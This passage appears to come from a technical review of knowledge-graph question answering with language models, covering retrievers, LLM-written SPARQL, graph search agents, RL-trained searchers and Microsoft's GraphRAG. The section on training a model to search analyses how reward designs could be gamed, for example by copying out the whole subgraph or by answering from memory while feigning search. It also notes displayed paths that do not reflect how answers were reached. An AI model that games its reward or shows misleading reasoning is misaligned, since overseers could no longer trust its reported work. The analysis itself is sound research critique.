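The `z` vectors come from a ready-made text model and represent meaning. The `d` vectors encode where an entity lies relative to the question's entities. To compute them, the program gives the question's entities the value 1 and all others 0. In each round, every entity takes the average value of the entities that link to it. If the graph held only the two links in the path above, the values for a question about Canberra would be:

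| Entity | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthony Albanese | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The values for the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) therefore indicate that it starts one step from Canberra and ends two steps away, though its text never mentions Canberra. The program repeats the calculation following the links in reverse. In a real graph, where entities have many neighbours, most values are fractions.

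Nobody has labelled the relevant triples for every question, so Li and colleagues trained the network to pick out those on the shortest paths between the question's entities and its answers. For each new question, the system keeps the 100 highest-scoring triples. The table shows the average share of a question's accepted answers that appear among the retrieved facts.

| Retriever | WebQSP (%) | CWQ (%) |
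|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the question, as in KAPING | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| GNN-RAG | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| SubgraphRAG | 94.4 | 91.4 |

GNN-RAG's figures are lower partly because it returns fewer triples than SubgraphRAG, but on CWQ SubgraphRAG kept its lead when Li and colleagues cut its list of triples to the sizes the other retrievers used. When they gave each retriever's facts to Llama-3.1-8B, the model got at least one answer right for 86.6% of WebQSP questions and 57.0% of CWQ questions with SubgraphRAG's facts, compared with 78.8% and 54.4% with GNN-RAG's.

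Scoring triples one at a time can discard a fact that matters only because it connects two others. In *LSP-RAG*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vague relation such as "related to", which seems irrelevant until the previous step has reached the right person. Their retriever, a small language model, scores triples hop by hop and passes a learned summary of each hop to the next.

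### Recall against distraction

A longer list of triples is more likely to include the answer, but it also contains more irrelevant facts. Li and colleagues measured the harm these cause by giving Llama-3.1-8B triples drawn at random.

| Facts in the prompt | WebQSP questions with a right answer (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Random triples | 60.1 |
| Random triples, minus any that contain an answer | 33.5 |
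| SubgraphRAG's top 100 triples | 86.6 |

The model scored 18 points lower with useless triples than with no triples at all. It was prompted to answer from the triples, so it often abandoned answers it would otherwise have got right. Baek and colleagues had seen the same effect in a small GPT-3 model, which did worse with retrieved facts than without them whenever those facts did not contain the answer.

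True and relevant facts can mislead too. Sen and colleagues asked which book came first in the *Lord of the Rings* series. T0, a model with at most 11 billion parameters, answered correctly without any supplied facts. When Rigel supplied a triple stating that *The Fellowship of the Ring* follows *The Hobbit*, T0 answered *The Hobbit*. In another case, a random fact about Princess Leia's birthplace led a model to answer that she lives there.

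The best number of triples to retrieve depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B got markedly worse as the list grew, but increasing it from 100 to 500 triples raised the share of questions for which GPT-4o-mini gave a right answer from 90.1% to 91.2% on WebQSP and from 62.0% to 65.0% on CWQ. Stronger models should therefore tolerate more irrelevant triples and have less need for a precise retriever, though few people will read 500 triples to check one answer.

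### Queries written by a language model

A language model can also write a SPARQL query, which the database runs to get the answer. This is semantic parsing again, with a general model in place of a purpose-built parser. The model's training data usually includes plenty of SPARQL, but it may not include the identifiers a particular graph uses. In Wikidata, for example, the relation between a country and its head of government is P6.

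Recent systems give the model this information in different ways. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) looks up descriptions of the graph and example queries, has the model write a query, and then checks and refines it. In a public challenge, its F1 was up to 59% higher than the runner-up's. GRASP, which *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026) describes and builds on, lets the model explore the graph through function calls before it settles on a query. The extra steps can require many model calls. The agent in *Text-to-SPARQL Goes Beyond English* (2025) averaged 13 per question and reached an F1 of 54.8% on English questions.

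A query that runs may still be wrong. *Agentic SPARQL* (2026) tested models on questions that need facts from several databases. Across all models, 75.7% of 38,886 queries ran without error, but GPT-5.2 answered 42% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the setup, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B about 13%. *Learning to Refine* (2025) reports two separate figures, the share of queries that run and the share of answers that are right.

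Automatic repair usually starts when a query visibly fails. The system in *LLM-Assisted Modeling of Semantic Web-Enabled Multi-Agents Systems with AJAN* (2025), for instance, corrects a query that produces an error or returns no data. If a model is asked for the prime minister of Australia but uses the relation for head of state, the query runs and returns Charles III, so this kind of check doesn't detect the mistake.

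### What a user can check

Users who see an answer with the triples from its prompt can look up each triple in the graph and see whether any contains the answer, but neither check shows that the model used the triples. Li and colleagues found that earlier systems with fine-tuned language models gave many correct CWQ answers that the retrieved facts did not support. They suspected that some came from training, since more than 60% of CWQ's test questions have answers that also occur in its training set. If the retrieved triples had happened to contain those answers, users could not have told whether the model took them from the triples or from its training.

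A query does produce the answer, as in older semantic parsing, but it may not match the meaning of the question. In the Charles III example, a user would have to read the SPARQL to spot the mistake in its second line. When the graph lacks a needed fact, a model with facts in its prompt can fall back on knowledge from its training without indicating it, which an exact query cannot do. Researchers later measured this difference.

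### RouterKGQA

Some systems combine the two approaches. Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *RouterKGQA*, fine-tuned a small language model to write a chain of relations and a separate list of conditions. For "Which U.S. president graduated from Harvard and assumed office after 2000?", the output amounts to this:

```
start:      United States
path:       country.presidents → president.office_holder
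condition:  the person's education includes Harvard
condition:  the person's term began in 2000 or later
```

A program first runs the path without the conditions. If it returns anything, the program adds the conditions, converts the full query to SPARQL and runs it. The system calls a general model, GPT-4o-mini, only if the path returns nothing. The model breaks the question into steps and picks from paths that exist in the graph, so the repaired path always returns a result. On WebQSP, the system averaged 1.15 model calls per question, compared with about 11 for Think-on-Graph, where a model searches the graph step by step.

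In the table, "Hit" is the share of questions with at least one right answer among those returned.

| Version | WebQSP, Hit (%) | WebQSP, F1 (%) | CWQ, Hit (%) | CWQ, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 91.2 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 83.8 |
| No repair by the general model | 89.0 | 84.7 | 88.1 | 82.1 |
| No repair and no conditions | 89.5 | 75.6 | 88.3 | 46.6 |
| General model only | 86.1 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 59.3 |

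Without conditions, the Harvard question would return every US president, which counts as a full Hit because the right ones are on the list. F1 penalises the wrong names, and it fell by 35 points on CWQ. Yuan and colleagues call the Hit measure "Hits@1", although it doesn't depend on which answer comes first. Li and colleagues criticised other papers for the same mislabelling. GNN-RAG's best version scores 90.7% on WebQSP by Hit but 82.8% by Hits@1, so figures labelled "Hits@1" can't always be compared.

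RouterKGQA also had a training advantage because its small model learned from annotated SPARQL queries, while GNN-RAG and SubgraphRAG learned only from questions and answers. CWQ's questions were created from queries, so a model trained on such queries learns something close to how the test was made.

The answers come from a query, but the query may be wrong. In a separate measurement with Llama-2-7B as the small model, its first draft exactly matched the annotated path and conditions for 54.6% of CWQ questions, while the complete system scored 89.0% on Hit with that model. Some of the other drafts were presumably equivalent or were sent for repair, but a query that misreads the question can also return a right answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a path may run and still have the wrong meaning. Such a path never goes to the general model.

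The system can also answer a different question from the one the user asked. If the full query fails, the program drops conditions one at a time, first those on text and then those on numbers and dates. If the graph had no start dates for presidential terms, the Harvard question would return presidents from John Adams onwards. A user would have to see the final query, not just the first draft, to know why.

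### UltRAG

*UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written query but replaces the database with a neural network, because exact queries fail when the language model picks a slightly wrong relation or the graph lacks a link. GPT-5 writes a query as a chain of relations. UltraQuery, an existing graph network trained on other graphs, estimates how likely each entity is to satisfy the query, even where a link is missing. GPT-5 then receives the 50 most likely entities with their probabilities and chooses the final answer. None of the parts needs further training.

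Georgiev and colleagues ran UltraQuery and an exact query program on the same GPT-5 queries. UltraQuery put a right answer among its top ten about 24% more often, averaged across question types. Their main comparison used two newer test sets, GTSQA and KGQAGen-10k, because an audit had judged only about half of WebQSP and CWQ correct.

| System | GTSQA, Hit (%) | KGQAGen-10k, Hit (%) |
|---|---|---|
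| GPT-5 alone | 46.4 | 68.0 |
| GNN-RAG | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| SubgraphRAG, 200 triples | 84.3 | 89.8 |
| UltRAG | 92.7 | 92.0 |

These tests were easier than real use because the subgraph for each question contained the answer and the facts leading to it. In a harder version, the systems got only the question and all of Wikidata, which has about 116 million entities. UltRAG scored 72.9% on GTSQA and 84.0% on KGQAGen-10k. The next-best system, RoG, in which a language model proposes relation paths, scored 60.6% and 82.4%, so UltRAG's lead on KGQAGen-10k shrank to 1.6 points. On GTSQA, each UltRAG answer cost 1.4 to 1.7 cents in model fees, slightly more than the other systems.

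A user can read UltRAG's query, but running it again on a database may give a different answer or none. UltRAG's probabilities come from a network that can infer links missing from the graph, and GPT-5 may use its own knowledge to override them. GPT-5 chose one of the 50 candidates from the graph search in at least 94% of its responses.

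## Language models that search the graph step by step, 2023–2026

KAPING and SubgraphRAG fetch their facts once, before the language model answers, so the model cannot go back for a fact that the retriever missed. In Think-on-Graph (Sun et al., 2023), the model repeatedly chooses which links to follow from an entity until it judges that it can answer. The links it followed serve as the explanation. Think-on-Graph needs no training, but it needs many calls to a large model. Most later work has tried to get the same kind of path with less computation, either by having the model plan a whole path at once or by training a small model to search.

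### Think-on-Graph and the Canberra question

In the worked example, the task is to find the majority party in the country where Canberra is located. The search keeps at most three paths at a time and follows each for at most three hops.

1. The model picks out the entities in the question. Here there is only Canberra.
2. A program lists every relation attached to Canberra, in either direction. The model chooses the three that seem most useful and scores them. It picks "capital of", "country" and "territory".
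3. The program fetches the entities at the other end of those links, and the model scores them and keeps the best three. Here each relation leads to one entity, so there is nothing to choose: two paths end at Australia and one at the Australian Capital Territory.
4. The model reads the three paths and answers yes or no to the question of whether they are enough. For the majority party, they are not.
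5. Steps 2 to 4 start again from the ends of the three paths. This time the search finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model decides that it can answer.

Sun and colleagues worked out how many calls to the model this takes. `N` is the number of paths kept and `D` the number of rounds:

```
choosing relations:            N calls per round
choosing entities:             N calls per round
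asking whether to stop:        1 call per round
writing the answer:            1 call at the end

total = D × (N + N + 1) + 1 = 2ND + D + 1
```

With `N` and `D` both at 3, that is 18 + 3 + 1 = 22 calls. A variant, ToG-R, picks the entities at random and shows the model only the chains of relations, so it needs `ND + D + 1` = 13 calls. The formula leaves out the call that finds the question's entities, but it is still an upper limit because most searches stop early. The full method averaged 14.3 calls per question on CWQ and 11.2 on WebQSP.

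Sun and colleagues also tried using a lightweight text-similarity program instead of the language model to make the choices at each step, which reduced the number of model calls to four. On a sample of WebQSP questions, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 66.3%, and keeping five paths instead of three recovered only 2.2 points. Using the model to choose at each step therefore improves accuracy considerably, but it also makes the method slow.

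### Accuracy in 2023

The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent. Chain of thought means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, with no graph.

| Method | CWQ, ChatGPT | WebQSP, ChatGPT | CWQ, GPT-4 | WebQSP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 38.8 | 62.2 | 46.0 | 67.3 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.1 or 58.9 | 76.2 | 67.6 or 69.5 | 82.6 |
| ToG-R | 58.9 or 57.1 | 75.8 | 69.5 or 67.6 | 81.9 |

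The CWQ cells hold two figures because the paper's two main results tables swap the variants. With ChatGPT, one table gives the full method 57.1% and ToG-R 58.9%, and the other reverses them. The tables therefore leave it unclear whether the full method's extra calls help on CWQ, though the two variants were almost level on a sample of 1,000 questions (58.8% and 59.2%). The extra calls did help on SimpleQuestions, a one-hop test set, where the full method scored 53.6% and ToG-R 45.4%. Some later papers quote 57.6% and 68.5% for Think-on-Graph on CWQ, which match neither table.

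When the search kept only the most plausible path at each step, an older model scored 30.1% on CWQ and 46.1% on WebQSP, worse than the 37.6% and 62.0% it scored on the same samples without a graph. With only one path, the model has no alternative if it makes a wrong choice early.

Think-on-Graph's gain over chain of thought was also larger with the stronger model, at 23.5 points on CWQ for GPT-4 and 18.5 for Llama-2-70B. KAPING, by contrast, helped small models most. It uses the graph only to supply facts the model lacks, whereas Think-on-Graph also relies on the model to search the graph well, which a stronger model presumably does better.

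### Tracing and correcting an error

Sun and colleagues claimed that people can trace a wrong answer to the triple that caused it and then correct the graph. In their example, the question is which stadium hosts spring training for the team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. Think-on-Graph went from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies, and from the team to Bright House Field, the stadium's former name. When asked to recheck its paths, the model identified the stadium triple as the likely source of the error, and a user could then supply the newer name, Spectrum Field.

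The outdated triple was easy to find because the path had only two links, and a plain language model offers no comparable path to inspect. But the same model had answered "Spectrum Field" without the graph, so the triple had replaced a better answer. Spotting the mistake also took knowledge from outside the graph. Even the correction was out of date, because the ground was by then called BayCare Ballpark, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot answered. The test's accepted answer was the same outdated name that Think-on-Graph gave, so the mistake counted as correct.

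This was a single selected example. The paper does not measure how often people or models find the faulty triple, or how often they blame a correct one.

### Answers from the model's memory

In the Canberra example, the model supplies Albanese's party from memory because the graph has no relation for it. The prompt for the final answer tells the model to use the triples "and your own knowledge", but does not require it to mark which facts came from the graph and which from memory.

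In a second example, the question asks which state is home to the team whose fight song is "Renegade". The best path runs from the song to the Pittsburgh Steelers and stops there. The answer begins "Based on the given knowledge triples", then names the Steelers and places them in Pennsylvania. Only the first fact is in the triples, and a user could not tell this from the wording. The unsupported fact is common knowledge here, but a false one would have looked the same.

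If three rounds pass without enough evidence, the program drops the paths and asks the model the question without them. Sun and colleagues found that roughly 20% of the correct answers came from the model's memory alone and about 7% from memory and paths together, so more than a quarter relied at least partly on facts that appear in no path. They presented this use of memory as an advantage over ordinary graph search. It does improve accuracy, but a user who wants to check an answer needs to know whether it came from the paths, the model's memory, or both.

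They also compared the explored paths with the annotated queries for the same questions. Among correct answers, about 30% of the paths used exactly the query's relations, and about 21% used none of them. They took the 21% as a sign that the model finds new routes to the answer. Some of these paths may be new routes, but the 21% is suspiciously close to the share of answers that the model gave from memory alone, after the search had found no sufficient path. The paper does not report how much the two groups overlap.

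### Reasoning on Graphs: planning the whole path

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, replaced the step-by-step search with a plan. Their system, RoG, has the model write a relation path, which is a sequence of relations with no entities in it. For the prime minister of the country whose capital is Canberra, the plan would be:

```
capital of → prime minister
```

A program starts at Canberra and retrieves every path in the graph that follows the relations in the plan, in order. The same model then reads the paths and writes the answer with an explanation. Relations change less often than entities, so a plan, like a query, should still work after the facts it retrieves have changed.

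A model cannot guess how a particular graph names its relations, so RoG needs training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2) to raise this quantity:

```
objective = log P(answer | question, retrieved paths)
          + average over Z* of log P(z | question)
```

Here `z` is a relation path, and `Z*` is the set of the shortest relation paths in the graph from the question's entities to its answers. The first term trains the model to answer from retrieved paths, and the second trains it to write good plans.

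SubgraphRAG also learns from shortest paths, but a shortest path can reach the right answer through a relation the question didn't ask about. For example, Canberra has both a "capital of" link and a "country" link to Australia. If the training question is "Which country has Canberra as its capital?", both links count as correct plans with equal weight, even though Sydney also has a "country" link to Australia.

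RoG scored 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ by Hits@1. The ablations, scored by F1, show what each half contributes.

| Version of RoG | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| No plans, so no retrieved paths | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random paths from the graph | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| Every retrieved end point returned as an answer | 49.6 | 22.3 |

Luo and colleagues wrote that random plans did worse than no plans, but this is true only on WebQSP. On CWQ, random plans did almost four points better than none, so part of the gain there may come from having any facts about the right entities in the prompt. As the last row shows, returning the end point of every path the plans retrieved on CWQ found 68% of the accepted answers, but only 19% of the returned answers were right. The model has to pick among the paths, and its reasons for picking one are not in the graph.

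One of the paper's own examples makes this visible. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. Two paths come back, identical up to the last step:

```
1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena_stadium → Busch Stadium
1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals → arena_stadium → Roger Dean Stadium
```

Roger Dean Stadium is the team's spring training ground. RoG gave the accepted answer, Busch Stadium, and cited the first path as its basis. But the second path supports Roger Dean Stadium equally well, so the model must also have used other information about the two stadiums or simply assigned one name a higher probability. The paper contrasts this with ChatGPT's answer, Sportsman's Park, which it calls a "hallucination", although the Cardinals did play there in 1946.

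### Graph-Constrained Reasoning

If the relations named in a RoG plan do not connect in the graph, the plan retrieves nothing. When it does retrieve paths, the model can still misquote them. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as the RoG paper, cites an analysis that found hallucination errors in 33% of RoG's reasoning. Its system, GCR, prevents the model from writing a path that is not in the graph.

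A language model writes one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before it starts, a program collects all paths of up to two hops from the question's entities, writes them out as text and stores them in a trie. This is a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch, so the program can look up quickly which tokens may come next. While the model writes a path, the program multiplies each probability by 1 or 0:

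```
P(path | question) = product over i of  P_model(token i | question, earlier tokens) × C(i)

C(i) = 1 if the tokens so far are the beginning of some stored path
C(i) = 0 otherwise
```

Suppose the model has written "Canberra →" and is choosing a relation. The table treats each relation as one token to keep the example short, and the probabilities are made up.

| Next relation | Model's probability | On a stored path? | After the constraint |
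|---|---|---|---|
| prime minister | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| capital of | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 |
| country | 0.15 | yes | 0.15 |
| territory | 0.05 | yes | 0.05 |

With the constraint, the model most likely writes "capital of", and the next step can only be Australia. Without it, the model would most likely have written that Canberra has a prime minister.

The constraint applies only to the path, and the model then writes a tentative answer without it. GCR passes ten of these path-answer pairs to a second, general model (ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini), which writes the final answer, also without the constraint.

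With GPT-4o-mini in that role, GCR returned at least one right answer for 92.2% of WebQSP questions and 75.8% of CWQ questions. It was also much cheaper to run than Think-on-Graph. Luo and colleagues measured the following averages on WebQSP:

| System | Hit (%) | Seconds per question | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 75.1 | 16.1 | 11.6 | 7,069 |
| RoG | 85.7 | 2.6 | 2 | 521 |
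| GCR | 92.6 | 3.6 | 2 | 231 |

The comparison favours RoG and GCR, because both were trained on WebQSP questions and Think-on-Graph was not. The training mattered more than the constraint, which restricts a model to real paths but does not help it choose the relevant one. When Luo and colleagues applied the constraint to Llama-3.1-70B without fine-tuning it, the system scored 38.5% on WebQSP, below the 55.5% that the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored with no graph. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters scored 87.5%.

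### What it means that a path exists in the graph

Luo and colleagues describe GCR's reasoning as faithful, with "zero reasoning hallucination". They call a reasoning path faithful if it occurs in the graph. Such a path can still be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which requires it to accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

Luo and colleagues removed the constraint and measured what share of correct answers came with a path that was actually in the graph. The constraint guarantees a share of 100%. Without it, the share on CWQ fell to 48.1% but accuracy barely changed, so the answers there can hardly have depended on the paths. On WebQSP, removing the constraint also lowered accuracy, so the real paths probably helped there.

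One of their cases asks where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the constraint, the model wrote a path from Russell through "place of birth" to Tampa, then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct but contradicts the path. With the constraint, both the path and the answer give Mobile. A reader would find the second version convincing, but the model also answered correctly without the constraint, so the constraint may have changed only the path it displayed.

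In another case, the path exists in the graph but doesn't prove the answer. Asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, GCR produces a path from Ferguson through "children" to his son Thomas, and from Thomas through "parents" to Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Every triple is true and so is the answer, but the path shows only that the two have a child together, not that they are married. The same two relations also lead back to Ferguson himself.

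The constraint guarantees that each triple is in the graph, that the triples connect, and that the chain starts from an entity in the question. It does not guarantee that a triple is still true, as with the Phillies' stadium, or that the chain matches the question's meaning. It can also exclude the right reasoning, because the trie holds paths of at most two hops and so has no complete path for a question that needs three. Yan and colleagues later grouped the CWQ questions by number of hops, and GCR scored 79.0% on one-hop questions but 47.7% on those with four or more.

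The same system worked with other graphs without further training. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 91% to 94% on CommonsenseQA using ConceptNet, and from 75% to 79% on MedQA-USMLE using a medical graph. These gains are small, and part of the first may be because CommonsenseQA was built from ConceptNet.

### Training a model to search

Think-on-Graph depends on a large general model to make sensible choices at every step. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to train small models to make these choices, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same question several times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the reward measures only the answer, training does not directly favor a sound path over a bad one that happens to reach the right answer.

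*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents KG-R1, whose prompt lets the model query the graph up to a fixed number of times. The model must write out some reasoning before each query. A program then runs the query and adds the result to the conversation, or an error message if the query was invalid. The model continues until it gives a final answer.

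### Explore-on-Graph: a reward for mentioning the path

In Explore-on-Graph (Yan et al., 2026), a separate step extracts a subgraph for each question and puts it in the prompt. The model explores by reasoning in writing about the subgraph's triples, and it never queries the graph.

Training starts with imitation. The model learns from long chains of reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for the training questions, after a filter has thrown out the faulty ones. Reinforcement learning follows, at first with the F1 score of the answers as the reward, and then with a second term for the path:

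```
reward = F1 of the answers + α × path reward

path reward = (reference triples mentioned in the reasoning) / (all reference triples)
```

The weight `α` sets how much the path counts. To get reference triples, a program finds paths in the graph between the question's entities and its answers, and Gemini discards those that don't fit the question. This addresses a problem in RoG's training, which treated any shortest path as a good plan.

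A triple counts as mentioned if the names of its subject, relation and object all occur somewhere in the reasoning. For the two-hop Canberra question, a text that contains "Canberra", "capital of" and "Australia" but never names Albanese gets a path reward of 0.5. The names need not be in the same sentence, and the text need not assert the fact, so "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" would earn the same credit. The formula also does not penalize irrelevant triples, so a model could in principle get the full path reward by copying out the whole subgraph.

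The path reward does not seem to have led the model to pad its responses with extra triples. On CWQ, its responses were shorter than those of a model trained on the answer reward alone (an average length of 1,528 against 2,067), and it mentioned slightly fewer triples for each correct one. It also covered more of the reference triples (72.3% against 68.9%).

Removing the path reward lowered accuracy modestly. Hit fell from 82.6% to 81.5% on CWQ and from 92.8% to 90.2% on WebQSP, and F1 fell by three to four points. Yan and colleagues call the path reward critical, but removing the imitation stage lowered accuracy far more, by 12 points on CWQ and 17 on WebQSP. The score they report as "Hit@1" is the looser Hit, as it is in RouterKGQA.

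The same Llama-3.1-8B system scored 86.6% on CWQ in the main results table, but 82.6% in the ablations and the breakdown by question type. Both figures are higher than GPT-5's 74.1% with the same subgraphs in its prompt. However, the Llama model was trained on CWQ's questions and GPT-5 was not. Such training also teaches a model the benchmark's answer conventions and errors.

### Search-on-Graph-R1: a reward for the answer alone

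Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026) return control of the search to the model in *Search-on-Graph-R1*. (This Sun is not the Sun of Think-on-Graph.) The model's only tool is a function that takes a list of entities and a direction and returns their neighbouring triples from a live copy of Freebase. If there are more than 50 triples, the function returns a summary of the relations so that the model can call it again for specific ones.

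In the paper's example, the question is "What is the state capital where the major export is Apple trees?" The model starts from the apple tree entity, passes through one of Freebase's unnamed linking nodes to Washington, and reaches Olympia. Earlier versions of the tool took one entity at a time, and models often looked up only some of the linking nodes and missed the answers connected to the others. Letting models pass all the nodes in one call fixed this.

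The training data come from a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, which sees each training question together with its correct SPARQL query. It translates the query into a series of searches, and the small model learns to imitate these without seeing the query. After that comes reinforcement learning with this reward:

```
reward = g × r × f(n)

g    = 1 if the model searched at least once and ended its answer in the right format, otherwise 0
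r    = 1 if the answers exactly match the accepted ones, otherwise 0
f(n) = max( 0.3, 1 − 0.05 × max(0, n − T) )
```

The last factor depends on `n`, the number of searches, and takes off 5% for each search beyond a limit `T`. Suppose the limit is five and the model attempts one question eight times. Two attempts are right within the limit and earn 1, one is right after eight searches and earns 0.85, and five are wrong and earn 0. GRPO, the training method, subtracts the group's average (0.36) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.46). The results are about +1.4 for the two quick successes, +1.1 for the slow one and −0.8 for each failure. They determine how strongly training makes each attempt more or less likely.

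This reward does not depend on which triples the model fetched. Training uses the path only in the imitation stage, where the searches follow the official query. The results show how much that stage contributes. All rows use Llama-3.1-8B. GrailQA is another Freebase test set, designed to include relations that a model has not seen in training.

| Version | WebQSP (%) | CWQ (%) | GrailQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
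| No graph, best of three prompting methods | 62.2 | 42.0 | 28.8 |
| Search tool, no training | 50.9 | 35.3 | 55.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 80.9 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| Imitation only | 89.6 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91.7 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

Figures elsewhere in the paper for the same versions differ by up to three points, about as much as reinforcement learning adds in the last row. Reinforcement learning added more when the model had fewer examples to imitate, raising accuracy by 7.8 points with 2,700 CWQ training questions. Without training, the model did worse on WebQSP and CWQ with the search tool than with no graph. An untrained small model apparently cannot do the searching that GPT-4 does in Think-on-Graph.

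The trained model beat every system in the paper's comparison that relies on an untrained large model, including Think-on-Graph with GPT-4. Sun, Hao and colleagues also report a lead of 6.1 points over Explore-on-Graph on CWQ, but they use the lower of its two published scores. The lead over the higher score is 2.1 points, and the two papers define their scores differently. The method also needs correct queries for training, which gives the model the same advantage on CWQ that RouterKGQA has. The researchers tested their method only on Freebase, with the starting entities given.

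### What the rewards check

Sun, Hao and colleagues criticise Explore-on-Graph because its model can cite triples that do not exist and can fall back on memory when the subgraph lacks the answer. Both criticisms are fair, since Explore-on-Graph's path reward compares strings and its answer reward does not depend on where the answer came from. Sun, Hao and colleagues say the model in their own system can get knowledge only by searching and cannot fall back on memory.

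The reward requires one search, but it does not require the answer to appear in the search results. A model that looked up Canberra, ignored the result and named Albanese from memory would earn the full reward. Answering from memory is a real possibility on CWQ, because many of its test answers also occur in its training set. A program could compare each answer with the logged search results and count the mismatches, but the paper does not report such a count.

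KG-Hopper, another system from 2026, does try to reward the reasoning itself. Sun, Hao and colleagues use a language model with 70 billion parameters to grade each reasoning trace and a smaller one to check the answer. They report scores of 76.9% on WebQSP and 58.2% on CWQ, well below the other two systems. The grader can judge whether a trace is plausible, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer.

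The search log of an agent such as Search-on-Graph-R1 is still better evidence than reasoning the model writes about triples in its prompt. The log records what a program fetched, so the model cannot have invented the triples in it. But reinforcement learning also shortened the log, reducing the average number of searches behind a correct answer from 2.68 to 2.28 on WebQSP and from 4.98 to 4.80 on CWQ. Sun, Hao and colleagues take this to mean that the model learned more direct routes. It could also have learned to stop looking once it recognised the answer, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

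## Graphs built from documents by a language model, 2024–2026

Every system described so far, from KagNet to Search-on-Graph-R1, starts from an existing graph, such as ConceptNet or Freebase. Most organisations have no such graph of their own affairs. A law firm or a hospital has contracts, reports, emails and minutes, and Wikidata contains almost none of the information in them.

Plain retrieval-augmented generation cuts the documents into passages, turns each passage into a vector, and puts the few passages closest to the question into the prompt. This works well if one passage holds the answer, but less well if the answer has to be pieced together from several passages or the question is about the whole collection. Since 2024, researchers have tried to handle the harder questions by first having a language model build a graph from the documents.

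### Extracting entities and relations

Older extraction systems chained separate programs that found names, found relations, matched names to entities and fitted the results to a schema, a fixed list of allowed types. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues explain in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) that these programs needed annotated data and a lot of engineering for each new subject. A language model can do most of this work from one prompt. Some pipelines then check its output against a schema, delete duplicates and merge different names for the same thing.

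Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, illustrate extraction with an invented news item about a chipmaker, NeoChip, whose shares have just begun trading and which a firm called Quantum Systems acquired in 2016. The model should extract the two companies as entities, each with a short description, and the relationship that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public. But the item does not mention the ownership ending. A parent company often keeps a majority stake after a listing, so the model would be guessing that ownership ended then. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships may not be explicit in the text.

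GPT-4 found almost twice as many entity mentions in one sample when it read 600 tokens at a time as when it read 2,400. Longer chunks cost less to process, so Edge and colleagues also tried to find the missed entities in them by telling the model that it had missed many and asking it to look again.

### Microsoft's GraphRAG

Edge and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, call their system GraphRAG. It works as follows:

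1. A language model extracts entities and relationships from each chunk of text. A program merges entities with identical names into one node and gives more weight to links that recur.
2. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves. It then divides each community into smaller ones until no further split is possible.
3. The model writes a report on each community from the descriptions of its nodes and links. For a large community, reports on its parts replace details that do not fit in the prompt.
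4. When a question arrives, a program shuffles all the reports from one level and deals them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100.
5. The program discards answers rated 0, and the model combines the most helpful of the rest into a final answer.

Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on podcast transcripts of about a million tokens and news articles of about 1.7 million. The podcast graph had 8,564 nodes and 20,691 links and took 281 minutes to build. A language model wrote 125 broad questions for each collection, such as how podcast guests see the effect of privacy laws on technology. These questions have no reference answers, so another language model compared the answers in pairs. It judged GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive than those of plain retrieval in 72% to 79% of comparisons and more diverse in 62% to 81%, but it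 judged plain retrieval's answers more direct.

The experiment also included a system without a graph, which summarised the source text itself in batches. It beat plain retrieval on comprehensiveness in 83% of the podcast comparisons, so most of GraphRAG's advantage seems to come from covering the whole collection. GraphRAG's best reports beat this system only 57% of the time on podcasts and 64% on news. Edge and colleagues also counted the factual claims in each answer. GraphRAG's answers averaged 32 to 34 claims, the graph-free summaries 31 to 33 and plain retrieval 25 to 27. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, and the counts do not measure whether the claims were true.

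The graph's clearest benefit was reducing the text read per question. The top-level podcast reports came to about 27,000 tokens, compared with a million for the transcripts.

### A language model as the judge

Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, tested how much such verdicts depend on the order of the answers. They asked GPT-4o to compare a summary from plain retrieval with one from GraphRAG, then swapped the order and asked again. The verdicts changed substantially and sometimes reversed. The order also affected GPT-5.4's verdicts, but less. Edge and colleagues had repeated each comparison five times, which averages out random variation but not a bias toward one position.

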